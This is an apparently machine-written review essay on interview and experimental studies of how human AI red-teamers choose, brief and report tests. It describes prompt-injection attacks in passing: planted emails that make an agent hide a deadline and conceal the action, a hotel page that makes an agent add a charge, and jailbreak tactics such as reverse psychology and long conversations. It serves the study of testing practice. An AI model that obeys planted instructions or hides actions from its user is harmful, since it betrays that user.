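# Qualitative studies of how AI red-teamers actually work

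## What AI red-teamers do and where their choices enter

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail so that somebody can fix or report the failure, which might be a hateful joke, a leaked password or a payment to the wrong person. A red-teamer, or tester, is anyone who does this, paid or unpaid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and often with developers taking part. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe it as methodically probing a system the way an adversary would.

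*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems, and the practice spread through computer security. The people who build or defend the system under test are still called the blue team.

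AI red-teaming is recent. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), an interview study, traces it from a team Microsoft set up in 2018 to the rush of red-teaming after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. That October, a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of some powerful models to share their red-team results with the government.

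Not all security professionals accept the name "red-teaming" for this work. In their field, a red team examines a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, while much AI red-teaming consists of typing prompts into a model. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that most AI red-teaming was routine checking that companies should have done anyway, and that red teams exist to find what nobody has considered. The disagreement is partly about professional territory, but it also matters in practice, because a tester who thinks of the job as prompting will probably never check company procedures, such as who can approve a refund.

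AI red-teamers include company employees, outside specialists, crowdworkers, academics and hobbyists. Large AI companies keep salaried red teams and also bring in outside specialists; OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4. Anthropic once paid several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly. Contract testing now seems to be an organised trade, judging by *Area Manager, Red Team*, a job advertisement from the data company Scale AI for managers who will each oversee some 30 to 45 testers working on text, images, video, audio and agents. In China, *Organization Matters* (2025) found engineers and product managers who red-team alongside other duties. Academics build collections of attack prompts. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed hobbyists who broke chatbots in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared, including an artist,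 a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

Language models also write a growing share of the attacks, as *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes. Human red-teamers' work is harder to see from outside, partly because non-disclosure agreements often cover it, as Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*.

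### Testing a chatbot and testing an agent

To test a chatbot, the tester types a probe, which is a message meant to provoke a failure, and reads the reply. If the reply breaks the developer's rules, the evidence fits on one screen.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. It can fail by taking a wrong action, and the text that misleads it may not come from the user. Agents read data from services such as Gmail or Salesforce, and *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) stresses that the user neither writes nor controls what these services return. Testers can therefore probe an agent by planting a document where it will read it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. They can also change the conditions of the task, for example by sharply raising a price halfway through a purchase.

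The record of a test therefore gets longer. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results in one run. A branch point is any step where the tester could intervene or the agent could act differently.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public contest with 464 participants that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI companies and with British and American government institutes. Each scenario had an ordinary user task, a place where an attacker could insert text, a harmful action to bring about, and criteria for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The contestant tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

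In most scenarios, a contestant had to pass two checks. Software looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls. A judge model, an AI model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, then checked that the agent's closing message did not reveal the action. Testers and users who read only that message will conclude that the run went well.

Results like these are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of probes judged to have produced a failure. In the contest, it ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Dingeto and Leeney, who also tested planted instructions, report 32% to 81% across eight models. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. The contest counted every attempt, including rough drafts, and required concealment, whereas Dingeto and Leeney had an AI attacker work on scenarios in which the user's permission was vague. Readers need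 to know about these choices to interpret either set of results.

The contest's organisers also specified the one place in each scenario where the hostile text would go and the exact action it had to provoke, so contestants chose only the wording. A tester at a company usually has to work out the place and the action too, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

### The usual four steps

Singh and colleagues find that most exercises so far follow the same outline. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to identify or elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour and test future models.

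Each step limits the next. The choice of testers affects which problems they find, because people notice what they know about. A physician will catch bad medical advice that a security engineer would miss. Access ranges from a public web page to a version of the model without its filters, and testers cannot test a component they cannot reach or do not know exists.

The invitation comes with a brief, which is everything a tester receives before starting. It contains instructions, scope, rules, a time limit and usually a threat model and a harm taxonomy. A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, by what means and to whom. A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of categories for planning tests or labelling results; the volunteers at DEF CON worked from 21 categories. The tester then works mostly by trial and error, reading each response and adapting the next probe.

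The last step is less conclusive than outsiders tend to assume. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody uses the red team to prove a system safe. Red-teamers find a problem, and separate measurement has to establish how common it is.

This describes the work from an organiser's point of view, and covers the hours in which a tester decides what to do next with only the word "invite".

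### Two days with a travel-booking agent

In an invented example, a company has built a travel-booking agent that reads the customer's email, browses the web and can pay with a stored card. Before launch, one tester gets two days with a copy of the agent, a fake inbox and a dummy card. In the standard task, the customer wants a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, for under €900 in total. The agent finds the invitation in the inbox, compares flights and hotels, pays, and sends a summary. What the company learns will depend on five decisions: what the brief covers, what to try first, whether to follow up a lead, whether a result counts as a finding, and what to write down.

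The product team settles most of *what the brief covers* before the tester starts. Its threat model is a stranger who can email the customer or put up a web page. Its harm taxonomy lists unauthorised payments, leaks of personal data and offensive language. The rules put real hotel websites off limits. Because the team was thinking about attackers, the brief doesn't cover a customer who gets a bad trip without one, such as a non-refundable fare for someone whose emails mention that the dates may change. Real teams have the same trouble. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues.

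On the first morning, the tester has to choose what to try first. She could plant an instruction in an email, build a fake hotel page, pose as the customer and ask for something forbidden, or raise the fare between search and payment. She picks the email because planted emails worked on earlier jobs and filling an inbox takes minutes, while building a convincing hotel page takes half a day. If a colleague asked why she disguised the instruction as a change of venue, she might say only that it felt promising. Researchers would call this a tacit heuristic, a working rule that a tester follows without writing it down and may be unable to state fully. Companies start from hunches too. Gillespie and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its method, which begins with a hypothesis about where the highest risks lie and adjusts from there.

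By noon she has tried eleven emails, and the agent has ignored ten. On the eleventh it opens the link in the message, starts typing the customer's passport number into a form, stops before sending it, and goes back to looking for flights. She runs the same email twice more and nothing happens. She must decide *whether to follow up or drop it*. The agent can clearly go either way just after it reads the email, and she could spend the afternoon testing that step with different senders and wording. But the brief also covers web pages, which she has not touched, so she drops it.

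Testers abandon many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants made 271,588 attempts and asked for a verdict on 67,634, about one in four. The rest must include both dead ends and drafts that testers built on, and the totals don't show how many were leads like the passport form.

On the second day, the agent starts to follow an instruction on the hotel page for booking assistants to add a €38 "arrival guarantee". In two of ten runs it adds the guarantee and pays, though the total stays under the customer's €900 limit. A *finding* is a result that the tester or the company accepts as a failure worth reporting. The tester thinks this is one because the customer never asked for the extra. A product manager could reply that the agent kept to the customer's limit.

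In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that harmfulness is "constructed through choices about prompts, categories, evaluation metrics, and collaborations", rather than discovered as a fixed thing. The €38 payment supports a somewhat weaker claim. It happened regardless of what anyone calls it, but whether it was a failure depends on a definition that nobody had set. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. By that standard, an agent too suspicious to pay a real hotel's city tax would also belong in the report.

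With three hours left, she has to decide *what to write down*. *O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026), a career profile in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, explains that testers are supposed to document the conditions of a failure so that other teams can reproduce it. She can do that for the €38 payment, and she can report its attack success rate as either 20% (two payments in ten runs of the hotel page) or about 9% (two payments in all 23 runs). The passport form failure happened once and she could not reproduce it, so she leaves it in her notebook. For the inbox, she writes, accurately, that eleven planted emails produced no unauthorised payment. She leaves out the fare jump, which she never got round to trying. She also leaves out a non-refundable ticket that she watched the agent buy during one of the hotel runs, because the brief had no category for it.

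The final report contains only what was left after all five decisions. The company's engineers can now fix the €38 payment, but they will not hear about the passport number, and they may well conclude from the line about eleven emails that the inbox is safe.

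## Who has been studied, and what interviews can show

A researcher can't learn from the travel company's report why its tester dropped the passport form. They would have to ask her or watch her work. Nearly everyone who has studied red-teamers has used interviews.

Most of what outsiders know about how AI red-teamers work comes from five interview studies with 110 participants in total. For the newest, a conference poster titled *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* (2026), Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners about how testing practices affect what testers report. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds a small think-aloud study in which 11 industry red-teamers voiced their thoughts while trying a new tool. No diary study of red-teamers seems to exist.

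| Study | Published | Interview dates | People | Who and where | Method | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Preprint 2023, journal 2025 | December 2022 to January 2023 | 28 | People who broke chatbots and discussed it online; employers included Microsoft, Google and universities in four countries | Interviews with live demonstrations; grounded theory | No formal exclusions, but recruitment began with the most active posters |
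| Singh and colleagues | 2025 | August 2023 to May 2024 | 26 | Practitioners, officials, academics, contractors and participants in public events | Interviews; observation at three public events; grounded theory coding | Testing inside companies, which they did not observe |
| *Organization Matters* | 2025 | Not given | 17, of whom 15 in the formal study | Company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers in China; two women | Interviews; thematic analysis | Testers whose work did not concern harm to users |
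| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 2026 | Not given; at least one around 2024 | 22 | People who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, in eight countries | Interviews; thematic analysis | Images and other media, mathematics, security exploits, code generation |
| Ji and Shea-Blymyer | 2026 | Not given | 17 | "Practitioners", with no further description | Interviews; thematic analysis | Not given |
| *PersonaTeaming* | 2026 | Not given | 11 | Industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team AI | Think-aloud sessions and an exit interview | Participants' ordinary work, since the researchers set the tasks |

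"Red-teamer" means a different job in almost every study. Inie and colleagues interviewed people when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Asked to name the activity, only four of the 28 interviewees offered "red teaming"; other suggestions included "scrying" and "alchemy". Singh and colleagues' interviewees include auditors, policy experts and three community-college students who took part in the DEF CON exercise. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues spoke to people who work on datasets of attack prompts, which others can then run against their own models. Company testers like the one in the travel example appear mainly in Ren, Cheon and Li's *Organization Matters*, and even there only eight of the 15 people in the formal study worked for technology companies or testing firms.

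### How access shapes the samples

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe their recruitment in enough detail to show where company testers drop out of the process. They searched public collections of datasets and code, chiefly Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and listed 107 candidate projects, only 19 of which came solely from industry. They ranked the projects by downloads, citations and GitHub stars, and sent 76 invitations, starting from the top. Sixteen went to people working in industry, three of whom accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60 invitees.

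With so few people, that gap (19% against 32%) could be due to chance. The starting list probably did more to shape the sample. Testers whose employers keep their prompts secret have no public dataset, so they would not have been invited. Of the 22 participants, 15 were PhD students, one was in high school, and all had backgrounds in computing. The study is good evidence about how researchers build public tests, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside companies.

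Inie and colleagues also recruited the most visible people first. They began with those most active in online discussions of breaking chatbots, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Singh and colleagues and *Organization Matters* also used this method, called snowball sampling. It suits a field with no membership list, and an introduction from a friend can persuade someone who would ignore a stranger's email. But people mostly recommend people they know, who may well have learned the same tricks in the same forums. The method also did little to diversify the sample. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

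Singh and colleagues began recruiting interviewees through the contacts of their two organisations, the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The Alliance was a community partner in the DEF CON exercise that the researchers observed. Such ties make it easier to reach interviewees, but also make it more likely that those interviewees share the researchers' interest in public participation. The researchers wanted a range of people with a stake in red-teaming and say they did not aim for a statistically representative sample.

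*Organization Matters* got closer to paid testing, but its participants had an average age of 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Testers take time to develop working rules, so the study may be a better guide to how organisations treat junior testers than to what experienced ones know. Its account of how women end up testing pornographic output also relies heavily on one of the two women in the sample. The researchers turned away two people who tested AI in textile factories, because failures there led to defective cloth rather than harm to users.

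Confidentiality limits what studies can report even after people agree to talk. Inie and colleagues list job titles separately, in alphabetical order, so a reader cannot tell whether a remark came from a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission) or a student. Singh and colleagues describe one interviewee only as "an industry practitioner focused on AI safety". They had promised anonymity and had little choice, but nobody outside the study can compare testers at a large developer with testers at a start-up.

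For readers interested in agents, the biggest gap is in what the interviewees had worked on. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded security exploits and code generation, which are both close to what agents do, and 19 of their 22 participants focused on single messages and single replies. The interviews are also older than the publication dates suggest. One of the 22 said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch, which would place that interview around 2024. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023 and note that many of the attacks they saw no longer work, but argue that the thinking behind them remains relevant. That is plausible for habits such as trial and error, but less so for deciding where to intervene in a forty-step agent run, which chatbot testers never had to do.

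Ji and Shea-Blymyer present their work as preparation for testing agents. Their abstract does not give the 17 interviewees' employers, countries or experience, so readers cannot judge how many had tested an agent.

### How interviews become findings

Most of these researchers used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can reorder them, skip some and follow up on unexpected answers. *Organization Matters* asked people about their role, a typical day and their testing strategies, in interviews lasting 26 to 102 minutes. Inie and colleagues used a looser format and explained the study's aims only at the end, so that people would describe the activity in their own terms.

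In thematic analysis, researchers label transcript passages with short descriptions called codes, then group the codes into broader themes. The two interviewers in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study each coded the first few transcripts alone, then merged their lists and settled disagreements by discussion. They finished with 47 detailed codes under 21 general ones. Discussion makes the labels consistent, but two people with similar training can still overlook the same thing.

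Grounded theory is more ambitious. Researchers start without a hypothesis, begin analysing after the first interview and use the results to shape later ones. They aim to end with a theory of the whole activity, including its causes, how people do it and its consequences. Inie and colleagues attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages before consolidating the tags. One of their early interviewees became a co-author and helped with the coding, which added useful inside knowledge but also meant that a subject of the study was analysing its data. The first author coded the last 13 interviews alone.

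Inie and colleagues mostly choose not to count opinions. They argue that interviewees hold views with different strength, and that a method used by only one practitioner is still a way of doing the job. Studies that do count need similar caution. When *Organization Matters* reports that 11 of 15 people had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, the figure describes only those 15 people. Interviews can show that a practice exists and how someone explains it. To find out how common it is, a researcher would need a sample drawn from a known population of red-teamers, and no list of red-teamers exists to draw from.

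Inie and colleagues and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues both report reaching saturation, the point at which new interviews stop adding to the categories or challenging them. If they are right, more interviews with similar people on the same questions would have added little. Saturation doesn't show what the researchers would have learned from kinds of people they never approached. For example, interviews with 22 people who write single prompts could reach saturation, and an interview with someone who plants files for an agent to read could still add something new.

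The number of interviews needed also depends on how fine the categories are. Interviews will stop adding anything new to a broad category like "borrows ideas from other testers" after a handful, while a list of the small signs that persuade testers to stay with a lead might keep growing for years. A study of tacit heuristics needs this finer detail.

The reason given for ending recruitment can also change between versions of a study. In their 2023 preprint, Inie and colleagues wrote that they capped the number of participants when the categories became saturated. In the journal version, they add that fairly few people were posting openly and that 28 participants were enough for the method. Both explanations can be true, but a shortage of people to interview is a different reason for stopping than a lack of new answers.

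### Can testers report their own working rules?

Inie and colleagues' interviewees used words such as "intuition" and "magic", which suggests that they relied on tacit heuristics. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what people who rely on such heuristics can usefully tell an interviewer.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often supply a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, while believing they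 remember the real one.

They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to a tester's work. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord so that it swayed, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Most did not credit the hint and felt that the idea had just come to them. A red-teamer who skims an attack in a forum and thinks of it days later could likewise believe the idea was their own.

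K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), that the value of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what they are attending to. If they voice those thoughts as they work, without stopping to justify them, the talking may slow them down but hardly changes what they do. Reports get worse with delay, and also when the researcher asks for reasons, because the speaker may have to infer an answer. On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were about things the subjects had never attended to.

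The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Ericsson and Simon accepted that an expert using a well-practised skill can recognise a situation and respond without any intermediate thoughts to report. Both sides would therefore be wary of a tester's explanation of a hunch weeks later. They disagree mainly about how far to trust what she says while she is working.

Suppose the travel-agent tester had talked aloud on her first morning. She could have said, "The hotel page will take half a day," because she had that thought, and there is little reason to doubt that it influenced her. But the idea of disguising the instruction as a change of venue may have come to her fully formed, in which case a recording would capture only her typing. A month later, she might tell an interviewer that agents trust messages about logistics. That could be the rule she followed or a theory she formed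 while answering.

One person told Inie and colleagues that he had assured a model he was trying to do the right thing, and added, "Maybe it's reverse psychology. Anyway, it seems to have worked." The researchers list reverse psychology as a technique. His account of what he typed is fairly solid evidence, but he offered his explanation of why it worked only as a guess.

After their first interview, Inie and colleagues began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud, to get at tacit knowledge. This is the best feature of their design, but somebody who agrees to give a demonstration will probably pick an attack that already works. The interviewer then sees the finished attack but not the search that produced it.

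The sessions in *PersonaTeaming* come closer to a search. Each participant received three seed prompts (example requests for harmful material) and had about ten minutes to rework them by hand. Participants then spent ten minutes with a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and half an hour with the new tool, which rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an invented character. The researchers logged between 15 and 21 actions per person, so they could compare what people said with what they did. Only the first ten minutes resembled ordinary work, and even then the researchers had chosen the harms and participants did not have to decide whether to spend hours on a lead.

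Inie and colleagues describe a larger task study by Yu and colleagues, in which 92 people tried to jailbreak language models, meaning to get them to ignore their restrictions. People without technical training succeeded, though those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Researchers can use such a study to classify attempts and measure success, but they learn little from it about how people make choices when they plan the work themselves.

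Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent of the stocking study on red-teamers, though it would be cheap to run. Researchers could give two groups the same harm taxonomy in different orders, watch where each group starts, and then ask why. If the order changed where people started and none of them mentioned it, readers of interview studies would have some idea how far to trust such explanations.

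### Asking and watching

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give two reasons for using interviews. First, outsiders rarely get to watch the work, because companies test in confidential settings and academics usually keep projects to themselves until publication. Second, they argue that observation could help uncover tacit parts of the work but doesn't show why people do what they do, while interviews can bring out the trade-offs and assumptions behind a choice.

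The argument from access is strong. The argument about reasons is weaker, because Nisbett and Wilson trusted people's accounts of their reasons least, and Ericsson and Simon also had doubts about asking for them. It works better for slow decisions than for quick ones. Someone who spent months choosing harm categories for a dataset, and argued about them with co-authors and reviewers, had to state reasons along the way and can probably recall them. A tester will also remember that a manager told her to stop. Neither case is much like choosing the next email to plant, so interviews are more trustworthy about briefs and office politics than about the choice of a probe.

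To guard against idealised memories, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions before the interview and asked about particular decisions. Participants would find it harder to claim that a dataset covers every kind of harm when the interviewer has read its list of categories. But published work includes only what researchers kept, not the prompts they discarded, and authors have an interest in defending what they published. The method is also of little use with company testers, who may have published nothing.

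A log of the tester's own session, including the failures, would be a better basis for an interview. Agent testing can easily produce one, because a trajectory already records each step. None of the researchers who describe their methods at length reports going through such logs with interviewees.

Researchers can also combine observation with interviews in a workplace ethnography, where they spend months with a group and ask about the work as it happens. An ethnographer at the travel company could have seen the agent start typing the passport number and the tester move on, then asked her within a minute what she had been thinking, while she still remembered. No long ethnography of the red team at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) appears to have been published.

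The nearest thing is the fieldwork by Singh and colleagues, who attended three events. These were the DEF CON exercise, a January 2024 event where experts tested models for election misinformation, and an event the following month in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They could talk to participants in the queue and listen to experts on stage. But the events were short and public, and the people testing there didn't have to worry about delaying a product launch or disappointing a manager.

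Insiders can describe work that outside researchers may not be allowed to observe. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from their work at Microsoft, including that the human element of red-teaming is crucial. Their experience covers far more products than a visiting researcher could hope to see, but they are writing about their own team and choosing their own case studies. An outside observer could check their account against the sessions in which nothing worked, but only if a company gave that observer access to its red-teaming shortly before a product's release.

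## How the brief decides where testers look

Interviews are better evidence about testers' briefs than about their hunches. They suggest that much of where testers look is decided before anyone sends a probe, because someone has already chosen the harms, words or old prompts they will work from.

A chatbot accepts any text, and an agent can also encounter any email, web page or price. "You can't make a judgment on an infinite amount of things," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues, adding that somebody therefore has to sort behaviour into desirable and undesirable types. Whoever does the sorting strongly influences what testers find.

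### Keyword lists and managers' hints

The narrowest briefs in the interview studies are lists of words. One tester in *Organization Matters* worked for a large social media platform, on a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member of his four-person team monitored part of a list of keywords. They met to coordinate, but he said they discussed only the assigned keywords and had no broader goal to discuss. Nobody on the team had the job of noticing a harmful comment that used only ordinary words, such as a cruel joke under a post about a funeral.

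Another participant, a risk management expert, helped test a government-developed chatbot. He received a list of about four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The testers then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

A team can divide up such a list, a manager can track progress through it, and another team can repeat the test. Checking for a term also makes sense if a regulator has banned it. But five thousand entries are less thorough than they look, because they all test for the same kind of failure, a forbidden string in the output, so a chatbot that discussed a banned subject in euphemisms would pass.

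The expert's manager also steered testers away from strategies documented online, telling them, "Use your imaginations," on the reasoning that engineers would already have fixed those strategies. That was a reasonable guess, but companies have red teams to check such guesses. If the engineers had blocked only the published wording, a small variation might still have worked, and testers who followed the instruction would probably not have tried it.

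Other industry testers in the study got their targets from conversations with clients, watching aggressive users, or hints from developers. University researchers mostly chose their own targets, using their expertise or earlier papers. Hints can narrow a search as much as a list does. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs in that training, and so walk into the developers' "defense trap".

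Changing a word can also widen a brief. A product manager working on an AI system for schoolchildren said that his team usually described bad content as "not good" instead of "harmful", and also tested for misleading material. For that team, a polite but wrong explanation of fractions would count as a failure, even though it wouldn't appear on any list of sensitive terms.

### Borrowed prompts bring borrowed harms

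Researchers who build sets of attack prompts seldom have a manager who gives them a list of what to test, but ten of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had started from somebody else's data. Two took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 500 attack strings. Another used BeaverTails, which contains about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs and sorts malicious questions into 14 categories of harm. Each of them adopted the dataset creators' idea of harm along with the prompts.

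Some researchers said they reused existing datasets because little else was available when they began. One chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so that the comparison would be fair. If two researchers attack with the same prompts, a difference in their results probably comes from their methods. But any gap in the original data recurs in each paper that reuses it.

Sampling from a dataset narrows the search again. One participant mostly chose requests for illegal advice, which he called "most important and most straightforward" and ranked above fake news about celebrities. He may well be right about their importance, but choosing harms because they are straightforward means some get more testing simply because they are easy to recognise.

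A dataset can also contain many prompts but little variety. BeaverTails has more than 100 entries labelled as harmful actions, but the participant who used it found that most were rewordings of the same action. Another participant said much the same about AdvBench.

Some participants used software to select prompts. One ran conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool to find hostile prompts, then kept only those whose replies another program, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. If either program misses a harm, the prompt is left out of the dataset, and later users can't tell it was excluded.

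Another participant used a classifier from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a 2021 Meta project, and said he had inherited its definition of toxicity. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reprint the brief the project gave its crowdworkers. The workers had to mark whether each reply would be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The brief listed hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and workers had to disregard factual errors. The participant was therefore testing for harm with a rule written for 2021 chatbots making small talk with strangers, and polite advice to take a fatal dose of paracetamol might well pass it.

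People who start from scratch make similar choices, but more visibly. A research scientist in Israel described how his team built a dataset about stigmas. They asked people about stigmas, read papers, and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. They would probably have dropped a stigma that is powerful in rural India but puzzling to an American.

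Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged the definitions they inherited. One participant did, and removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another standard collection, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. He may have been correct, but removing the prompts narrowed the search further.

Researchers can also define the categories after collecting the attempts. One participant fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another collected real users' attempts to break a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk. With fixed categories, somebody at least tests each one. Sorting afterwards leaves room for risks the researcher didn't expect, but it covers only what people happened to try, and another researcher might have sorted the attempts differently.

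### The rules of an event

Organisers of public events also write briefs, even if participants experience them as the rules of a game. The categories at DEF CON included factual errors, bias and misdirection. Singh and colleagues report that the organisers scored the exercise like a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers win points for each challenge they solve. This scoring gives contestants a reason to collect easy points first and to abandon a subtle bias that takes an hour to demonstrate.

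Other formats lead testers to look for different failures. Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge held a month earlier, concentrated on harmless-looking prompts that cause image generators to produce harmful pictures, which directed testers towards harms that anyone could encounter by accident. At the January 2024 election event, participants saw five models' answers to the same question and assessed them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Because completeness was a criterion, an answer that omitted the voter registration deadline would count as a failure, one that testers in a chatbot jailbreaking contest would have had little reason to look for.

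Where testers look also depends on whom the organisers invite and what they invite them to do. The election testers included state and local election officials, who would recognise a wrong deadline. In Tulsa, the organisers combined red-teaming with exploring how people might use AI in key areas of Black life, so participants had a reason to start from their own needs rather than a list of attacks. But at all of these events, people tested systems that developers had already built, so they could show that a chatbot gave bad answers about voting but had little say in whether anyone should build a voting chatbot.

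Even a very open brief contains suggestions. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers in 2022, it let them judge what was harmful. But its brief, which Feffer and colleagues reprint, discouraged obvious profanities and gave four example topics, including asking how to rob a bank. A worker who had half an hour and no ideas of their own would probably start with one of the four.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and found that organisers gave people between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some organisers also limit the length or number of messages. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue capped each message at 30 words, which rules out the long invented scenarios that many jailbreaks depend on. One contest gave no points to entries that used more than a set number of turns. This discourages slow approaches, even though a participant in Alvarado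 Garcia and colleagues' study had found that a model that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may answer it after a longer conversation that hides the purpose.

These effects follow from the rules, but to measure how large they are, an organiser would have to give similar people the same system to test under different rules.

### An experiment with 45 briefs

Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but with language models in place of the people. They first used their review to find out how real instructions differ. They could analyse only what organisers had published, and they identified thirteen dimensions:

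- how specific the risk area is;
- the length of the instructions;
- whether they include examples;
- whether they define harm;
- the expertise that testers need;
- the system under attack and how testers reach it;
- what testers may and may not do;
- the tester's role, such as writing prompts or judging replies;
- how somebody evaluates the results;
- the format for reporting them;
- limits on time and other resources;
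- whether testers work at the same time;
- payment and other incentives.

The review also found that organisers brief people and models differently. They usually give people a goal and then tell them what not to do, but they often tell an attacking model that no legal or ethical limits apply, because it may otherwise refuse the job.

For the experiment, the researchers chose five real briefs written for people. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and ranged from 73 to 373 words. A language model rewrote each one for three areas of risk (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version added the example of step-by-step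 instructions for making the poison ricin.

The same model then read each version and wrote 100 attack prompts. It improved them with a standard automated method called PAIR, which revises a prompt based on the target's replies. The researchers sent every attack to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. This produced 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 remained for analysis after the researchers discarded cases where a model failed to respond properly. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

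| Property of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high |
| Examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
| Definition of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |

Briefs with examples produced 50% more successes than briefs without them, while briefs with definitions produced fewer than briefs without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition sets a limit and may prompt a refusal. They also suggest that a short brief leaves the attacker free and a long one supplies material for a cover story, while a medium one restricts the attacker without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

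The partial recovery at the highest level of specificity came from psychological harm alone, where the rate fell from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227. The rate fell at each step for the other two areas, from 0.192 to 0.153 for autonomy and from 0.146 to 0.125 for physical harm. The subject also changed along with the precision. The middle version of "autonomy harm" was about copyright, and the most specific one asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from precision and how much from copyright being a different problem.

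Attackers with the broad physical-harm brief succeeded against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, 13.9% of the time. When the brief named ricin, they succeeded 5.3% of the time. Feffer and colleagues think the explicit requests triggered the model's refusals, which seems likely, since developers train models to refuse well-known dangers. A company that tested only for ricin would have concluded that its model was much safer than the broader test suggested.

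#### Does the brief matter as much as the model?

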